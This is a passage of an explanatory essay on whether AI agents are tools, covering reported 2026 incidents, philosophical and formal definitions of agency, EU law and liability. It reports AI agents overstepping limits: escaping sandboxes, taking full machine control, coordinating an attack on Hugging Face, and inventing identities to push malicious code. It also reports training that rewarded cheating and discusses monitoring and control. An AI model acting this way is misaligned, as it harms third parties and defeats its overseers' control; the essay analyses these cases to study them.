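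The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

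OpenAI found cases in which training rewarded an agent for going out of bounds. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely afterwards. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page didn't let it set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing increased during one training run behind the research model.

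### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The agents were supposed to solve a fictional hacking challenge. According to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026), from 25 to 28 July agents directed unsanctioned activity at what were in practice real people and organisations.

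Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

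Accounts differ on what AISI had told the agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute had not explicitly told them what they must not do on the internet. OpenAI said that its model's two actions broke the rules in the test prompt, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Perhaps the prompt restricted internet use only in general terms, which would make both statements true. If so, the case shows a gap in the instructions more than a breach of them.

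### The case for operator error

People who see these events as ordinary misconfiguration have considerable evidence. Both organisations gave hacking tasks to models that were good at hacking, and both had removed safeguards first. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports the institute as saying that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

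OpenAI also made the mistake of giving its agents tasks that were probably impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model. The people who built the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. This strongly suggests that the impossible tasks influenced the agents' behavior.

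Staff also had warnings. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, when one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Later that month an internal team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alarm to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the internal server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed the tests three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames gaps in monitoring and governance.

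The best evidence on this side is an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident, which measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get than under the test settings. The result is preliminary and comes from a company with a product to defend, but it suggests that operators have a great deal of influence over what an agent does.

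### What misconfiguration leaves out

Removing a filter from an agent makes harm more likely, but it explains only why nothing blocked an action, not why the agent attempted it. OpenAI staff did not ask for an attack on Hugging Face, and AISI staff did not ask for invented identities.

Being given an impossible task doesn't force an agent to break in either. The agent can leave it unsolved, as a student can leave an exam question blank. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 of them would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. The 20,000 figure is a low guess, and the even spread simplifies the design. Only about 1,200 agents used the message board, so most agents with hopeless tasks would have stayed off it. Time explains some of the difference between agents, because those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board.

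The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents, but this low rate doesn't show that the rest would have declined to join, because many of them probably never had the opportunity. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They were hardly a random sample, as most had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat. AISI's test is easier to interpret on this point because its agents had internet access from the start. In 112 of its 122 runs, they took no unsanctioned action.

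That test also compared seven models on the same challenges. If the configuration alone had produced the behaviour, the 19 actions should have been spread more evenly among the models, but five of them took none. The numbers are small, and one long run can contain several actions. Still, the results suggest that something about Mythos 5 itself, which AISI had not put there, also mattered.

METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions AISI's finding that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated. Testers were looking for misbehavior in many of these cases, so the findings are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

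OpenAI does not defend the view that operator error alone explains the Hugging Face incident. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

### Two kinds of mistake

The two readings are mostly about different steps. As an operator, OpenAI made mistakes about surroundings and permissions when it left impossible tasks in the test, let sandboxes share a server and ignored alarms. Earlier, as the developer, it had made a mistake about the objective by rewarding an agent for copying a hidden library. These two kinds of mistake are easy to confuse when one company does both jobs. AISI only operated the models it tested, and any tendencies it found were already in the models when it received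 them.

The evidence supports explaining the attack on Hugging Face by both the operator's settings and the model's training. Better settings would probably have prevented the attack, and a model that stopped when it ran out of permitted methods might have done so too. Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's findings about rewarded cheating make it plausible that training produced the tendency to continue past that point. Nobody has yet shown this for the research model itself, for example by retraining it without those rewards and repeating the test.

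So it isn't true in general that agents do only what their operators tell them to do. Operators' instructions and settings change how likely an action is, sometimes enormously, and in most runs the agent stays within them. But their effect depends on tendencies the agent acquired in training, and an operator who doesn't know those tendencies can't tell from the instructions alone what the agent will do in situations the instructions don't cover.

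Developers can at least test a model for such tendencies. In its own new tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

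## Is a system with learned behaviour still a tool?

The word "tool" can describe a role or a way of working. As a role, it means something that people use, control and answer for. As a way of working, it usually means something that does nothing by itself and has no purpose of its own. A hammer is a tool in both senses. A sheepdog has the role of a tool, since the shepherd directs it and may have to pay if it bites a walker, but it doesn't work like one, because it looks for another way to bring in the sheep if someone has shut the usual gate.

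Nobody wrote the Yokkaichi controller's rule for moving its valves. That fact about how the controller works doesn't determine whether people can use it, control it and answer for it, which is what many people mean when they call AI a tool.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the fullest recent cases for calling AI a tool in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They write that people "can and should remain in control of" AI. Neither claim depends on who wrote the system's rules. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan suggests that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expects the change to take decades.

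They accept that with machine learning, programmers collect training examples instead of writing the logic for each new task. They also describe failures that developers did not foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its predictions in the tests were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

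Narayanan and Kapoor see failures like this as a major reason why people are slow to adopt complex models where mistakes can do serious harm. They say people keep control by testing, regulating and supervising AI systems, and that more and more jobs will consist of this work. This claim is much more modest than the one about the toaster, whose owner doesn't have to do any of that.

The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI is not normal, because its risks are emergent and even its developers don't know them in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, focusing mostly on what governments should do. They oppose restricting what companies may release because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, and would rather strengthen defences across society. They also acknowledge that an attacker, unlike a hospital, can use a new capability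 immediately.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further, calling the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", particularly the idea that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. The incidents of summer 2026 tested this objection.

### Advising and acting

An older argument locates the difference between tools and agents in who carries out the plan. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. He thought it had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. In outline, the two designs differ only in their last step:

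```
both:    find the action A that gives the highest value of P, given data D
tool:    show A to a person, with its likely effects and some alternatives
agent:   carry out A
```

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route that the driver is free to ignore. He expected people to build powerful AI the same way, because a program that explains its suggestions is useful and lets users catch its mistakes.

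Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that year that the last step matters less than it seems. Drivers can judge a route because they know what a good one looks like, but nobody could check a plan with ten thousand steps in an unfamiliar science. Approving such a plan would be close to letting the program act. The program would also have to choose which effects to mention, and to choose well, it would need a good model of what people care about. Building that model is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

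The trained policy at Yokkaichi only recommended valve settings for six months, then began moving the valves itself. By Karnofsky's definition it changed from a tool into an agent, although nothing in the suppliers' accounts suggests that anyone had changed how it chose its moves. His distinction is therefore about the role people give a system. It is useful because the operators could reject a bad setting during those six months. Yudkowsky's objection has little force there, since experienced operators can judge a valve setting, but it has more force for an agent that writes thousands of lines of code overnight.

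In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued more broadly that advanced AI need not take the form of one agent with one long-term goal. Companies develop AI services for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part, each with limits on time and resources. Together, he argued, many such services could do nearly everything people want, including developing new services, and people could use some of them to check others. One of these services could be an agent without controlling the rest.

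Drexler's picture fits the AI industry fairly well, since customers do buy translation, coding and forecasting as separate jobs. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with it. Each of OpenAI's agents had a single narrow task and a limited budget, but several hundred of them worked together on something nobody had assigned. A narrow task therefore limits what an agent does only if something enforces the limit.

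### Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took nearly the opposite position in a speech he published in October 2025. He said people were dealing with a creature, not a simple, predictable machine. He thought developers grow AI systems more than they make them, and he criticised people who offer the word "tool" as reassurance. One of his examples was the boat that circled in a lagoon for points, which he had helped to describe nine years earlier.

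The best argument for Clark's word, "creature", is that researchers now have to study models much as biologists study an organism that nobody designed. They test a model to find out what it can do, and change its internal features one at a time to find out how it does it. But "creature" also suggests drives and feelings, and none of this is evidence of those. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Korea Times, 2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face attack. A viral infection is complex and involves coordination, yet nobody supposes that a virus feels anything. The article argues that people are more willing to attribute loyalty or fear to AI agents because the agents use language.

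If we set aside drives and feelings, Clark's claim is that nobody wrote the systems' behaviour and nobody can fully predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept both points, but they disagree with Clark about whether people's means of control will keep up with what the systems can do.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to that question on 14 September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and write that known methods would have prevented the attack. They distinguish alignment (changing a model so that it is less likely to act harmfully) from control (restricting and monitoring it from outside). They think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment, and that AI companies should be liable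 for what their agents do.

They also list their own mistakes. They paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

They have moved some way towards their critics on the "can" in their original claim. In 2025 they argued that keeping control required no technical breakthroughs. They now write that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and that people will keep control as agents improve only if they invest enough in it. They think the incidents support another of their views, that warning signs appear early, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is fair for the known cases, but any misbehaviour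 that agents hid successfully would not have been reported.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, defends the word "tool" more strictly. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the incident on neglect of "very basic engineering practices". She says the models have no autonomy or intent, and that claiming they do lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its product sound powerful. She is right that the company benefits from such claims. But who is responsible for the damage is a separate question from whether a system adapts its actions to reach a result, which researchers have proposed ways to test.

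### Comparing a rule with a goal

The formal tests use "agent" in a technical sense, based on how a system's behaviour depends on results. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. For a lawyer, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. Dennett's idea is that people can predict a falling stone from physics, but they predict a chess opponent better by assuming that she wants to win. The paper calls a system a device when an observer describes it with a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for that goal. Every system fits both descriptions to some degree,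 and the calculation compares how well they predict what the system did.

```
G = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × probability of the behaviour, given that goal)
D = sum over rules of (weight of the rule × probability of the behaviour, given that rule)

probability that it is an agent = G / (G + D)
```

This is Bayes' rule with equal odds at the start. The weights express how likely each goal or rule seemed before anyone watched the system, and they add up to 1 within each group.

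A robot in a maze with four exits has four possible goals, each with a weight of 1/4. A simple rule assigns one of four moves to each of three situations (a wall ahead, a clear path or a junction), so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible rules, each with a weight of 1/64. If one goal and one rule both predict the robot's path perfectly, and the path is impossible under every other goal and rule, the probability that the robot is an agent is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/64), or 94%. The goal is more probable than the rule because the observer had fewer goals to choose from. If the robot runs in circles, one of the rules will predict that well and none of the goals will.

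Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. A rule could use the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives −ln(probability) for each description, so a lower number is better, and a gap of 1 means the description with the lower number made the path about 2.7 times as likely as the other did.

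| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The answer depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. When each agent could have only one goal, the device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, where lower is better. When agents could change goals, the agent description's score fell to 30.3, making it much the better of the two. Orseau and colleagues therefore call the probability subjective. Two observers with different background knowledge can watch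 the same system and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this calculation considers only what a system did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. They instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in another way. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

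Their example is a mouse on an icy floor with a square to its left and another to its right. It goes where it means to with a probability of 75% and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The researchers can then change the conditions:

| Conditions | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
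|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse usually keeps its footing | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left, mouse usually keeps its footing | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese usually on the right, mouse usually slips | 30% | 70% |

If the mouse learns about each change and starts heading left, its choice depends on the consequences of its movements, and it counts as an agent. The mouse must learn about the change for this test to work. Researchers can let an animal discover the change over many trials, while they can just tell a person.

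Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy.

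The result of this test also depends on which quantities the observer chooses to measure. If researchers studying the CoastRunners boat recorded how often it hit targets but not the points, they would conclude from the test that its goal was to hit targets. The test can also wrongly count several agents with the same goal as one. Kenton and colleagues found this in a model of a human and a robot working together, where their procedure assigned all the decisions to a single agent.

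*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and calls what it describes "functional" agency, as distinct from experience. A system could meet the definition without feeling anything, so the Korea Times article's claim about feelings could be true even if AI agents always meet it.

### Four systems under both tests

Neither team tested a refinery controller, a weather model or a language model, but their definitions give fairly clear answers for most of them.

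Orseau and colleagues say a thermostat is close to the borderline in their comparison, and so is a PID loop. The rule "move the valve in proportion to the error" is about as short as the goal "keep the level at the target", and both predict the same moves in a well-tuned loop. If a badly tuned loop causes a flood, only the rule predicts it. The loop clearly fails the other test. If somebody reversed the valve, so that opening it lowered the level, a controller with a gain of 0.5 would turn an error of 10 centimetres into 15, then 22.5, and would never reverse its response.

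The tests give different answers for a frozen learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi. Its rule is a long list of numbers, but "hold the level and save steam" is a short goal that predicts many of its moves. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that picked moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than its parameters do. Yet if engineers swapped the controller's two valves, the policy would keep making the moves it learned for the old arrangement, and Kenton and colleagues therefore count the policy and its training together as the agent.

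GraphCast is harder to classify in the first comparison. An observer whose rules include the equations of the atmosphere can use them to predict most of its output. An observer with only weather records might do better by assuming that GraphCast has the goal "keep the squared error low", which also explains why its forecasts miss many extremes. By the other definition, GraphCast isn't an agent, because its forecasts don't affect the weather and its parameters wouldn't change if they did.

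A language-model agent has frozen parameters too, but new information can reach it as text. If it reads in its instructions that a command which used to list files now deletes them, a capable model will normally stop using that command to list files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also changed their plans because they expected a scorer to disqualify them. This is the kind of adaptation Kenton and colleagues describe, although nobody set it up as an experiment.

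In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters find its way through mazes written out as text. They found no significant change in its performance when they mirrored the mazes, rotated them, or swapped the start and the finish. A memorised list of moves would have failed after such changes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first in every run.

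But even with the door gone, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route took it towards the key. "Reach the finish" therefore doesn't fully describe its behaviour. The experiment also didn't fully apply Kenton and colleagues' test, because "up" always moved the model up. A direct test would be to make "up" move the model down, tell it about the change, and see whether it adjusted.

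| System | Rule or goal? (Orseau and colleagues) | Adapts to new effects? (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PID loop | About even | No |
| Frozen learned controller | Leans towards a goal | No, unless the training counts as part of it |
| Learned weather model | Depends on what the observer knows | No |
| Language-model agent | Often a goal, with quirks | Often yes, if the text tells it what has changed |

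Learned behaviour is therefore not enough to make something an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, since two of the three learned systems don't meet their definition. By that definition, the language-model agent resembles the sheepdog more than the hammer. This limits what people can mean when they call it a tool, but they can still use it, restrict it and take responsibility for it.

### Where EU law draws the line

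Lawmakers also have to separate AI from ordinary software. The European Union's AI Act does this by defining an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". This distinction is close to, but not quite the same as, the one between written and learned behaviour.

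The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act's definition. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a system doesn't have to keep learning after its release, so a frozen model qualifies. The system needs some independence, but it meets this requirement if it produces an output that no person "explicitly and exactly specified".

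The Commission then names two groups of techniques that count as inference: machine learning, and techniques that draw conclusions from knowledge people have written down, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did. For example, an expert system for cars might contain the rules "if the engine turns but won't start, suspect the fuel" and "if you suspect the fuel, check the gauge". The program can combine them to produce the advice "if the engine turns but won't start, check the gauge", which nobody wrote as a single rule. Such a program counts as AI even though people wrote everything it relies on.

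From paragraph 40 onwards, the European Commission describes what falls outside the definition, and some of those systems do learn from data:

| Example in the guidelines | AI system? |
|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes |
| Expert system with rules from doctors | Yes |
| Trained model that speeds up an established optimisation method | No |
| Physics-based forecast in which a trained model estimates cloud processes or turbulence | No |
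| Chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula | No |
| Program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | No |

The Commission accepts that the optimisation systems it excludes from its definition of AI can infer, but says they don't go beyond "basic data processing". One sign of this is that people have used the method for many years. A physics-based simulation stays outside the definition even if a trained model estimates parameters or replaces a slow part of the calculation, because established physics still produces the forecast. Adjustments that only make a program run faster don't bring it within the definition either.

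Under these guidelines, the definition excludes a PID controller but includes the policy at Yokkaichi and GraphCast. It would also exclude the one-parameter model y = wx, even though nobody set w to 3 by hand, because a basic statistical rule can do the same job. Samuel's checkers program without its learning would be excluded like the chess program, but the version that learned its weights probably wouldn't be. Model predictive control is hard to classify. Refineries have used this optimisation method for decades, which suggests exclusion, but the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI.

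That conflict is one of several objections to the guidelines. The Commission counts expert systems for diagnosis as AI, but later gives "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as an example of ordinary software, without saying how to tell them apart. The hand-written chess program searches through consequences as an expert system does, and it is hard to see why only one of them should count as inferring.

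A more practical worry is that the test of long use could exempt software that helps decide whether somebody stays in prison. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications that make decisions using predictions about individuals, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most rely on decades-old regression methods. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in the paragraph on established methods, so a court that read that paragraph broadly could exempt such software from the Act.

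The Commission could answer that it had to sort products for regulators, not propose a theory of computation. It tells readers not to apply the definition mechanically and points out that the Act sets no requirements for most systems that count as AI, because its requirements depend on risk. That is a reasonable defence of an imprecise line. It also means nobody should use the Act to settle whether a program does only what people wrote.

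### Who answers for behaviour that nobody wrote?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

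Matthias's premise is plausible for blame, since people don't usually blame someone for a result that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. But the law has long made people pay compensation for harm from behaviour they didn't choose. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer gave sensible instructions. In many places, the owner of a dangerous animal is liable for harm it causes even if the owner did nothing wrong.

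Even ordinary negligence requires less foresight than Matthias's argument suggests. The JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, explains a formula that US courts often use, named after the judge Learned Hand:

```
negligent if  B < P × L
```

Under the Hand formula, an operator is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose monitoring an agent costs $50,000, and without it there is a 2% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, so an operator who leaves out the monitoring is negligent. The operator doesn't need to know which command the agent will run, only that harm of roughly this kind is likely enough to justify the precaution. OpenAI could hardly say it had never thought of its agents reaching the internet, since it had put them in sandboxes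 to prevent that.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should make developers and deployers pay when they can't fully anticipate what AI will do. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, expects existing law to be adequate, because courts adapted it to the internet without replacing it. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, warns that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead lawyers. She thinks the main difficulty is identifying whose conduct caused the harm when many people contributed to it. The Hugging Face attack involved unusually few parties, because one company had trained the models, designed the test and run it.

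In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that raised this question in a simple form. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly told him that he could apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

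Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was. It may have followed a script or generated its answers with a trained model. The tribunal didn't need to know which, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for it. The tribunal therefore treated the chatbot as a tool in the role sense without deciding how it worked, though a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

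California adopted a similar idea in AB 316, in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that somebody else was at fault, that their conduct didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law therefore addresses Khlaaf's worry about companies using autonomy to avoid responsibility, without requiring anyone to deny that the system was autonomous.

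The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

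So a manufacturer can owe compensation for something it neither wrote nor foresaw. In most member states, however, it can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company, and neither could Moffatt, who had lost only money.
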